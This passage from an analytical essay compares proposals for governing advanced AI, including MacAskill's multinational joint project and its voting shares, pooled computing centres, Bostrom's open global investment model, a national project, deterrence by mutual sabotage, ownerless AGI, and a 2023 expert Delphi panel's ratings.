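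MacAskill chose the five English-speaking founders because they already share intelligence, and the other four because they are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill left it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still buy in later, under the name "Chinese Taipei".

The founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. At that cost, the United States would pay $520 billion for its 52%, and the other eight founders would together pay $150 billion for their 15%, or about $19 billion each on average. Later buyers could take up 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy shares and receive profits but could not vote.

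In return for these benefits, members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, according to MacAskill's summary. The draft treaty is slightly looser because it would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved. Inspectors would check that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. That test would be hard to apply to today's general-purpose models, which already help with such research. The project could lower the FLOP limit as training methods improved.

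As a safeguard against an American takeover, six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the model weights. MacAskill suggests a standard technique called Shamir's secret sharing. A computer chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and gives each founder one other point on the curve. Any six founders can calculate the key because six points determine the curve, but five founders learn nothing about the key because their points are consistent with every possible value.

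This protects stored copies better than running ones. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. The kill switches are meant to cover that case, but they help only if the other founders act before someone copies the weights to chips the switches cannot reach. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own.

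Countries that do not join but observe the training limit and do not attack members would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would divide half of their 10% of the equity equally between countries and the other half by population. Any country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

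This is generous to a small country with no AI industry, which could not have built advanced AI anyway, but China would give up a great deal. If every country outside the founding group qualified, China would get about 1% of the equity. It could buy more by joining but would still be a minority shareholder in an American-controlled project.

### Who could outvote whom

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. Major decisions include deploying a model, limiting its values, choosing the company that builds the AI, and releasing the weights. Allies' ability to restrain the United States on these decisions depends on whose shares carry votes.

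| Shares that carry votes | United States | Other founders | Countries in good standing | Later buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% |
| All except the later buyers' 23% | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | None |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% | None | 25.6% |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None |

If every shareholder votes, the founders together have 67% of the vote, just over the 66.7% they need. If a single founder with an average holding did not vote with the others, they could fall short. The United States could then seek the missing votes from later buyers or countries in good standing.

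If companies hold the whole 23%, those shares carry no votes. The United States then has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds threshold alone. It would have exactly two thirds if 22% of the equity had no vote, because 52 is two thirds of 78. The United States would probably also start out with enough votes to pass the threshold alone, since nobody can vote with unsold shares. It would fall below two thirds only after other countries had bought more than one of the 23 points.

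As a further protection, MacAskill's summary requires the United States to have the consent of five of the other eight founders for a major decision, so any four founders could block it. But the draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that draft, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could release the weights, declare a country no longer in good standing or amend the treaty over the objections of every other member.

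It is also unclear whether countries in good standing vote. The summary includes their 10% in the distribution of votes, but the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If their shares carry no votes, the United States reaches two thirds of the votes once companies hold 12 of the later buyers' 23 points.

The note is explicitly a work in progress, and the missing rule may be an oversight. It is still the most important sentence to restore, because no other voting rule guarantees the allies a say regardless of how the shares are sold. No version lets the allies overrule the United States, because they have at most 48% of the votes even with the support of every later buyer and every country in good standing.

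This weakens one of MacAskill's arguments for a coalition. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group of democracies is less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. But when one country has 52% of the votes, its leader always casts the median vote. The argument therefore works only for major decisions, and only if those decisions require the founders' consent.

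### Shared computing centres

Governments could also share computing centres while each country develops its own AI. The Millennium Project (2023) lists a design suggested by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which all the most powerful chips for training and running AI would be kept in a limited number of centres under international supervision. A treaty would give every member access on equal terms. The Millennium Project (2024) had an expert panel rate the design.

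Shared computing centres would let supervisors see the large training runs, because no other site would have enough chips for them. Nobody could gain a secret lead simply by buying more hardware. Countries also would not have to agree on a common research programme or trust one company to build AGI for everyone.

But "symmetric access" could mean several things. Suppose the centres held a million chips and 190 countries joined. Equal shares would give each country about 5,300 chips, while shares by population would give India nearly 180,000 and Iceland about 50. Under either rule, the United States would give up far more than anyone else, since it has received most of the world's recent AI computing capacity. Equal access would not by itself make AI any safer. If the supervisors let one member train a dangerous system, they would have to let the others do the same, so the treaty would still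 need limits on what anyone could train.

Consolidating chips is easier if the large clusters don't have to move. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It on a draft treaty to halt AI development, proposes leaving large data centres in place, privately owned but monitored. Owners of smaller clusters would move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent. It is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

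That plan uses centralisation to stop AI development, whereas Yudkowsky's suggestion would give countries access to the chips for training. In both cases, the host country could send troops to seize a centre. Spreading the centres across rival countries would limit what any one government could seize, but each host would still have a head start over countries without a centre. Controls built into chips might eventually let supervisors monitor them wherever they are. The commentary estimates that strong versions would take two to five years to develop, and then more time to reach the chips in use.

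In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare an international monopoly on advanced AI to the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy. They expect such a monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles.

### Does a single project buy time?

MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. Once AI can do safety research, developers could get much more of it done in a month than they can today, so it is best to save the slowdown for then. A company with rivals close behind would struggle to pause at that point, but the joint project would try to build a large enough lead to do so.

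Larger training runs would provide part of the lead. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a run three times larger than a rival's gives about the same advantage as a year of better methods, and one ten times larger gives about two years' worth. Rivals would also be buying more chips, so the real lead would probably be shorter. The larger runs would also make AGI arrive sooner, a drawback MacAskill would gladly accept for more control over its development.

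MacAskill compares the project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of a joint project | Disadvantages of a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits on any one country's power, more legitimacy, a better chance of formal benefit-sharing and perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy, and more parties who could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | A better chance of a monopoly, which means less racing, and better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
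| A UN-led project | Easier to achieve, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy, and less chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project but has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. If either is true, there is less reason to concentrate so much power in one institution.

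Bureaucracy could slow the project enough to lose the lead it is meant to create. MacAskill proposes sharing only a few decisions with the allies, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core of the plan. This would keep daily work fast but exclude the allies from most of it.

Leaks are probably a more serious problem, because a thief who copied the weights could wipe out much of a two-year lead in an afternoon. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union. In 2024, no AI company could reliably stop organised criminals, let alone a determined state. A joint project could be more secure than the companies, since governments can vet staff and guard buildings, but each additional government adds people who know the secrets. Strict security would also slow the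 work and put off some of the best researchers.

The monopoly would at first cover only the project's members, so Chinese companies, which are only months behind, could keep developing AI unless China joined. Rendall and colleagues make this objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. His plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then impose its terms or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Including allies in the project would not remove the danger of a preventive war.

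A US-led joint project might reduce the risk that China turns to force. Belfield argues that a country losing the race can submit, negotiate or threaten force, and that fear of a surprise attack makes force more tempting. A joint project could ease that fear, because a US president would find it hard to persuade several allies and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The project could also show China some of its safety assessments without giving away its methods. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. An openly announced plan to get years ahead of everyone else could well have that effect, even if many allies signed it.

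The hardest objection to answer with better management is that a joint project would concentrate power. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could help an American dictator as well as guard against foreign ones. In its series, Forethought accepts that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were large enough, and treats this as a reason for a democratic coalition, temporary rules and credible promises to outsiders. But a government with a decisive lead in AI would have less need to keep its promises, so the safeguards would have to work before it got that lead.

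AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends buying time in the opposite way. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the plan treats a temporary monopoly by a few executives, officials or states as unacceptable, and lets many companies and countries catch up near the frontier. Everyone then goes slowly because others can check on them. This avoids giving one project so much power, but the whole delay depends on rivals verifying each other's compliance.

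A secure lead gives a project more time only if the project uses it to slow down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the safeguards a US government project would need, most of which would also apply to an allied project. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to refuse new training runs. Developers would have to make a positive case for safety at set checkpoints, and both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency halt. Those in charge would receive reports on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. Staff who disagreed could have a representative argue their case without naming them.

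MacAskill's draft lists deploying a model as a major decision, but not starting, continuing or pausing a training run. A two-thirds vote would set a general policy on when it was safe to scale up, and that policy could include mandatory pauses. Without mandatory pauses, the United States could use its majority on ordinary decisions to keep training during the period when the project was meant to slow down.

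Some of the benefits don't require a monopoly. Rendall and colleagues think countries might collaborate on safety research even if everything else failed, so that whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it. Another Forethought proposal, summarised in its series, would have the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed agreed thresholds, and convene other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft treaties, but the plan would not require nine governments to build a trillion-dollar project first.

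## Designs that leave development to companies or single states

A joint project would have to absorb or outcompete the companies that now lead the field. Simpler designs would leave those companies in place and widen their ownership, put one government in charge, or rely on rival states to hold each other back. Some people propose instead to spread AGI so widely that nobody owns it. None of these designs needs a treaty to start, but each would leave many people exposed to powerful AI they do not control.

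### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary companies build AGI, that people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them, and that the host country regulates them. Bostrom thinks the present industry is already a rough version of this, so the proposal is partly an argument against changing course, above all against nationalisation. He holds this view tentatively and mainly wants to let people compare the model with the alternatives.

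The model can have one company or several. In the single-company version, an American "AGI Corp" would sell shares on the stock market. Friendly governments could help it get ahead with subsidies and tax breaks, and by keeping advanced chips from its competitors. The company could also buy those competitors, and the US government would waive antitrust law. The version with several companies has none of these privileges and is much closer to today's market. Bostrom favors neither version. A single company could pause for safety work without losing a race at home, whereas competition would limit any one company's power.

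Shares could come in classes with different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares have 10 and class C shares have 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders might receive class C. A cap of perhaps 20% would limit any one country's holding. If one share in a thousand were class C and the rest class A, the class C holders would own 0.1% of the shares but have just over half the votes.

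Investors, especially foreign ones, need some assurance that the United States won't seize the company once it becomes enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges, overseas holding companies for some of the intellectual property, and data centres in several countries. The data centres could also require regular coded messages from other governments to keep running. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed messages from any four, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines.

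Bostrom also argues that American property law protects foreigners better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and in 1946 it cut Britain off from the nuclear technology Britain had helped to develop, despite an agreement between the two countries. The Fifth Amendment, by contrast, requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, including foreigners' property.

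This protects investors' money better than their influence. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take a company if it pays compensation, and shareholders who have been bought out no longer have a vote on how AGI is used. It is also hard to see how a court would value a company on the verge of superintelligence.

The host government would keep the power to block a product, stop the training of more advanced models or vet technical staff, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom calls this a dual veto, because a dangerous step would need the consent of both the company and the government.

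Such promises probably would not survive once AGI mattered to national security. The US government already reviews foreign investment in defence companies, and can cap foreign stakes or restrict foreign investors' votes. It would have strong reasons to treat an AGI company the same way. Bostrom thinks AGI companies might be even more exposed to government intervention than defence contractors, since they would make huge profits while employing few people.

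Open global investment suits short timelines because companies, stock exchanges and corporate law already exist. It suits a fast takeoff much less, because regulators could not write rules quickly enough. For that case Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a public-private partnership. A great deal would then depend on the judgement of a few people. Foreign investors would need to trust American courts to stand up to American politicians, but would not need to trust the politicians in general. Bostrom accepts that shares alone would not now persuade China to give up its own AI, though they might reduce the urgency. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, and expects people to need something else afterwards.

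### Is worldwide shareholding fairer?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that worldwide shareholding would be less unequal than an American government project. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It equals 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the curve that plots the share of the total held by the poorest fraction of the population against the size of that fraction.

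For the government project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle of ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.958.

To estimate the coefficient for worldwide shareholding, he starts from the figure for global wealth, 0.889. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of all wealth. He therefore adjusts the figure upward, to a rough estimate of 0.90 to 0.92.

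The gap is larger than it looks, because when a fraction *p* of humanity shares everything equally, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. A value of 0.90 to 0.92 is therefore as unequal as equal sharing among 8–10% of humanity. That is roughly 650 to 810 million people, while there are about 340 million Americans. But the nine founding countries in MacAskill's Intelsat-style plan have about 9% of the world's population. If all their citizens had equal influence, that plan would score about 0.91, no worse than worldwide shareholding.

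Equal influence among Americans is a generous assumption. Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice president, and a secret AGI project might be just as closed. If a few officials controlled it in practice, its coefficient for influence would be very close to 1.

Bostrom's figure for shareholding also overstates how widely control is shared, because he treats owning shares as having control. If some shares carry more votes than others, far fewer people could hold control, and even with equal votes per share, a shareholder with 51% can usually outvote everyone else. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares such fund managers to elected representatives, but people mostly choose an index fund for its low fees, and few know how its manager votes.

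The calculation also assumes that shares in AGI companies would be spread as widely as shares in general. Ownership would probably be more concentrated, because founders and early investors hold large stakes in the leading companies. Bostrom expects taxes to spread the profits further, though he concedes that most of the tax would go to the host country. The comparison is good evidence that a national project would exclude most of the world from ownership, but much weaker evidence about who would control a worldwide company.

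### Bostrom's case against joint projects

Bostrom thinks an AGI project modelled on CERN or Intelsat would take too long to set up, because governments would have to agree on a treaty and design an untested institution. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that his model would take months to set up and the joint projects would take years, although many entries in its comparison are based on its authors' judgement.

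A joint project would also be more likely to leak. A fully global one might employ people from nearly 200 countries, some with diplomatic protection, and any of them could steal code or models that were not yet safe. Bostrom also doubts that a multinational organisation could keep up with companies or a well-funded national project.

The people now in charge of AI would have little reason to welcome a joint project. Company leaders and investors would rather run their own projects than work under contract for someone else's, and governments would have to find money that private investors now supply. Bostrom adds that wealthy and powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to resist a government seizure. A joint project also might not prevent competition. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own satellite network, Intersputnik.

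That last point counts equally against Bostrom's model, as he admits. He also concedes that an official collaboration between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and that other countries might prefer an arrangement in which the United States did not tax their profits.

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether it amounted to letting the companies do as they liked. Bostrom replied that governments would regulate them, perhaps heavily. Another reader objected that Bostrom counts the companies' support as an advantage of his model, but they would support it much less if regulation were strict enough to restrain them. Bostrom responded that they would still prefer it to being shut down, nationalised or outcompeted by a government project. That seems true, but it means the model is easiest to adopt when it restrains companies least.

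The researcher Wei Dai objected that the model would reward the founders and early investors who had increased the danger. Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, partly to avoid endorsing the company. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules, but would accept higher taxes on extreme fortunes, such as an extra 10% on income above $1 trillion.

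Liability law could discourage recklessness in advance. A reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on LessWrong pointed to a formula by the economist Robin Hanson, under which a company would owe damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm to victims, *M* is a fixed positive amount and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as deception by the AI or an AI that improves itself. If *M* were $1 million, *H* $9 million and *F* 2, an accident with three warning signs would cost the company $80 million. This gives companies a reason to avoid near misses, but no damages payment could make up for a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or killed the people it owed.

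Critics also worried that the builders of a superintelligence could secretly make it favour them over the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that government officials abuse their positions too, and that he would need a reason to think companies were worse. This is a fair defence of company development when the alternative is a national project, but it doesn't solve the problem, because shareholders can vote at the annual meeting but have no way to inspect the AI's goals.

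### A national project

A national "Manhattan project" would put one government in charge of developing advanced AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in 2024. The government might nationalise the leading companies, favour one of them or form a partnership with several. It would then try to automate AI research and get far enough ahead to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.

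A national project could be hard to fund. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. That would now be roughly $150 billion a year, well short of the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects a single training run to cost by the end of the decade. A national project would therefore need either a much larger share of GDP than Apollo took or a lot of private capital.

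Barnett and Scher list seven ways such a project could fail:

- China could overtake it.
- Dangerous abilities could spread to terrorists.
- Rivals could sabotage it or start a war.
- It could run into limits of hardware or software.
- It could build misaligned AI.
- Superintelligence might not give it a decisive advantage, for example because other countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
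- Its own leaders could use it to seize power.

The project would have to avoid all seven. With an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, it would succeed about 48% of the time. The chances are not really independent, since a longer lead would leave more time for alignment. But a longer lead would also frighten rivals more, and trying to win quickly would make misalignment more likely.

Barnett and Scher rate the national project against three other scenarios:

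| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in of power or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, and Scher also worked on the draft treaty to establish a halt. Someone who thought alignment was easy would lower the "High" for loss of control. They would have less reason to lower the ratings for war and lock-in, because even a project that worked perfectly would threaten other countries and give its leaders enormous power.

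The project has real advantages. One government can order a pause, guard the model weights and impose safeguards without anyone else's agreement. If it found its own strategy too dangerous, it could switch to enforcing a halt. Barnett and Scher think a few centralised developers would be easier to stop than many separate ones.

A national project needs a timeline long enough to merge the companies but short enough that China cannot catch up. That window may be narrow because Chinese models are not far behind. A fast takeoff helps the project win, since a small lead could become decisive, but leaves less time to notice misalignment. The project needs almost no trust between governments to begin with, but other countries would have to believe that the winner would treat them well, and the winner's own citizens would have to believe that their leaders would give up extraordinary powers.

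### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government has less reason to make such an attempt if it knows that others would sabotage it.

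MAIM works by prevention, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Its aim is also more modest than that of nuclear deterrence. MAIM is meant to delay destabilising projects for some years while states set up better verification.

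Deterrence works only if a government can see what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is far easier to hide. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites.

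Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might attack because China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so.

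The government must also be able to hit the project in time. Its means range from tampering with training data, through cyberattacks on power supplies, to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think large AI projects are easy targets because their data centres are so big and hot that hiding them underground would be very difficult, and because security at most AI companies is poor. Barnett and Scher point out that security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for a rival government to get in. Sabotage may also become harder with each attempt, as the victim learns from it.

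Deterrence works only if detection and response together take less time than the rival needs to break out. If spies need two months to recognise a dangerous project and leaders need another month to act, they will be too late to stop a three-month breakout. David Abecassis, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, argues that automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Deterrence is plausible across most of that range, but it would be hopeless if the process took only days or weeks.

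The threat must then be frightening enough to change the rival's behaviour. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, observe that a country loses its project if it obeys and also loses it if someone sabotages it. It may as well try. Suppose a successful race is worth *G* more than stopping, and a failed one costs *C* more than stopping. If the chance of sabotage is *p*, racing pays when

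(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*

If a racer that fails loses only what it would have given up by not racing, *C* is zero and racing is worthwhile whenever sabotage is less than certain. With a 90% chance of sabotage, *C* would have to be more than a ninth of *G* to deter racing, and *G* might be as large as control of the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Early, limited attacks would show that worse could follow, and a country that protected its project against them would have less money and time for research. In practice *C* is above zero, since a country that races wastes its investment and risks a wider war. This makes a good case that threats can slow a rival, but a weaker one that they can stop a government determined to win.

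Both sides also need to know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line. Critics say the proposal has no clear red lines, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can also deter, as it does with cyberattacks on power grids. The suggested line has since become harder to monitor, because OpenAI's agents now do a good deal of the company's research and a foreign spy might struggle to tell 90% automation from 100%.

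Finally, the conflict must not spread beyond the AI project. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing in advance on a ladder of responses, placing data centres far from cities, and promising not to fortify the centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as an alternative to racing, but warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, missiles would be the only deterrent left. The standoff would then be dangerously unstable. Better cybersecurity, which almost every other design needs, would make it less stable.

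In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage with a lead of only months. They also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act so aggressively. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and that many of the dangers critics describe come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The second argument is a good answer to the objection that MAIM creates the danger of war, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces that danger.

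Deterrence can begin with very little trust, and governments could use it on short timelines because they already have spies and cyber units. It requires a takeoff that lasts at least months and AI that still depends on large, visible data centres. Falling computing requirements would weaken it. It also works only against projects that rivals fear. Barnett and Scher note that two countries could promise not to seek dominance over each other and still rush to build misaligned superintelligence for economic reasons.

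Arms control could make the standoff more stable. Inspections would help each side see what the other is doing, and dismantling data centres would lengthen breakout time. With enough of both, deterrence would look much like the monitored halt that Barnett and Scher prefer.

### AGI that nobody owns

Nobody would own a decentralised AGI, much as nobody owns the internet. Many developers would contribute code, data and computing power, and AGI might emerge from the interaction of their systems. The Millennium Project's expert panel rated this design, among others. Open-weight models are a partial version of it, since a company trains and pays for the model but cannot take the weights back once it has published them.

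The attraction is that no president or chief executive could use a monopoly on AGI to seize power. Nobody would have to trust a foreign government or buy shares.

Running a shared model is already easy, but training one without a central owner is harder. Scher and colleagues' estimate for a cluster of 16 H100 chips implies that a thousand such clusters could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days if they worked together without losing speed. In practice they would lose a lot of speed, because chips in different places exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building. The clusters would also cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, so even ownerless AGI would need wealthy contributors, who could gain a good deal of informal control.

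*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) argues that openness about safety methods and goals is plausibly beneficial, but that openness about source code and scientific results could bring competitors so close together that any who delayed for safety would risk falling behind. Delay would be hardest under full decentralisation, since no one could order a pause and no company would hold a licence that a government could withdraw.

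It would also give every malicious user the same abilities as everyone else. Supporters of "defensive acceleration" would respond by investing heavily in technologies that protect people. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described this approach in 2023. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Software may be easier to defend.

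Decentralised AGI is therefore a reasonable choice only if alignment is easy, takeoff is slow and defence generally beats attack. It requires little trust between governments but a great deal of trust in everyone who has a model, since one group with a dangerous model could harm everyone. Long timelines would give societies time to build defences before the most dangerous abilities spread. Decentralisation is also nearly impossible to undo, because a government can break up a company or close a national laboratory but cannot recall a model from millions of computers.

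## What expert panels and public surveys say

In late 2023, the Millennium Project asked an international panel which governance models would work. Most surveys since then have asked simpler questions, such as whether developers should pause or whether a country should work with others on AI. The answers are useful evidence of what voters and officials might accept, but weak evidence of whether a governance model would reduce risk.

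### The Millennium Project's ratings

In a traditional Delphi study, organisers send experts several questionnaires, each new one based on the answers to the last. The Millennium Project ran a Real-Time Delphi, in which participants could return as often as they liked, read each other's comments and change their answers until the deadline. It was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question.

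The panel rated the effectiveness of five models on a five-point scale. The averages below are recalculated from the raw counts, with "very high" scored as 5 and "very low" as 1.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body working with narrow AI systems | 51% | 20% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to other international bodies | 47% | 24% | 3.29 |
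| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 3.26 |
| The most powerful chips pooled in supervised centres | 42% | 36% | 3.07 |
| UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and one for AGI | 41% | 26% | 3.16 |

The top-rated model was a body of governments, businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations that would hand specific governance tasks to narrow AI systems, but its average rating was closer to "50/50" than to "high". Pooled chips ranked fourth by share of high ratings but last by average rating, because they received by far the most low ratings. The panel was divided about them, whereas a third of those who rated the two-division agency chose "50/50".

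About 180 people rated each model. If they had been a random sample of experts, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the four lower models would be practically tied. The averages would be enough to distinguish the top model from the bottom two, but not to rank the rest.

The panel for The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) was not a random sample, however. The organisers invited "all those studying or working on" the subject. About 39% of participants came from Europe and only 3% from Africa, and three quarters of those who gave their gender were men. Participants included Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and two science fiction writers. A broad panel makes sense for a political question, but this one's technical judgement was uneven. When asked about rules for AGI, 60% strongly supported making it respect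 Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one respondent pointed out that Asimov himself kept showing how the laws fail. About as many wanted monitoring for early signs of superintelligence.

A bigger problem is that nobody defined "effective". Several respondents said that decentralised AGI would happen anyway, which is a point about feasibility. Another objected that pooling chips would limit economic growth, which is a point about economic cost. The ratings probably mix feasibility and cost with risk reduction.

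The questions also did not specify a timeline, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty or level of trust between the great powers, which are the conditions that matter most. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, while another thought no global model could work until AGI was a mature technology. Two people with such different expectations could give the same rating for opposite reasons.

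The panel also did not rate a treaty to halt development, a joint project like MacAskill's, worldwide shareholding or deterrence by sabotage. Two of the five options it did rate were UN agencies that differed mainly in their internal organisation. The vote therefore can't show whether any of the more ambitious designs is better than a UN agency.

### The reasons behind the ratings

The comments are more useful than the scores. Supporters of a UN agency thought countries would trust it more than the alternatives. Critics called existing institutions slow, bureaucratic and politicised. One critic said that international bodies had struggled to enforce rules on land mines and chemical weapons, which inspectors can see, and that rules on AGI would be harder to enforce. Another wanted deadlines for decisions when members disagree, which would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff.

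One critic of pooled chips argued that anyone with a high-end gaming computer could develop AI. This was a weak objection to controls on the largest training runs in 2023, but it gets stronger as AI needs less computation to reach a given ability. Other critics said the centres would be an obvious target for hackers, and that a host country's laws might give its government access to them. One preferred to track chip sales and electricity use, which is close to what Belfield proposes.

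Those who liked decentralised AGI hoped that open development would let everyone see harmful uses and respond quickly. One respondent objected that "no ownership means no accountability". Another feared a class system of many free AGIs with little power and a few powerful corporate or government ones.

Respondents saw problems even with the winning model. They expected trouble choosing the members of the multi-stakeholder body, and one asked how its human members could oversee millions of AGI systems. Several thought the two-division agency would be unworkable because the line between narrow and general AI would keep moving and the divisions would quarrel over it.

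The panel agreed more readily on safeguards than on institutions. When it rated features of a licensing system out of ten, 70% gave a nine or ten to letting both people and software switch off an AGI that broke the rules. Only 29% gave that score to continuous auditing through software embedded in the AGI.

When respondents were asked for their own models, most borrowed from industries that governments already regulate. One recommended the rules for medicines, under which a producer must test its product before selling it and can lose its licence afterwards. Another wanted a UN agency in which no country had a veto. Having no veto would remove a major weakness of the draft halt treaty, but it would also remove a reason for the United States or China to sign it. One respondent expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research, beyond the reach of any UN agency, but the Delphi's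 questions about licensing covered only nonmilitary AGI.

The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), a 169-page report announced in August 2026, combines the Delphi with the views of 55 AI experts on 22 questions and five scenarios for 2035. According to its publication page, the governance material comes from the same Delphi. The ratings therefore date from 2023, when chatbots were new and agents could do very little AI research.

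### Experts on governance so far

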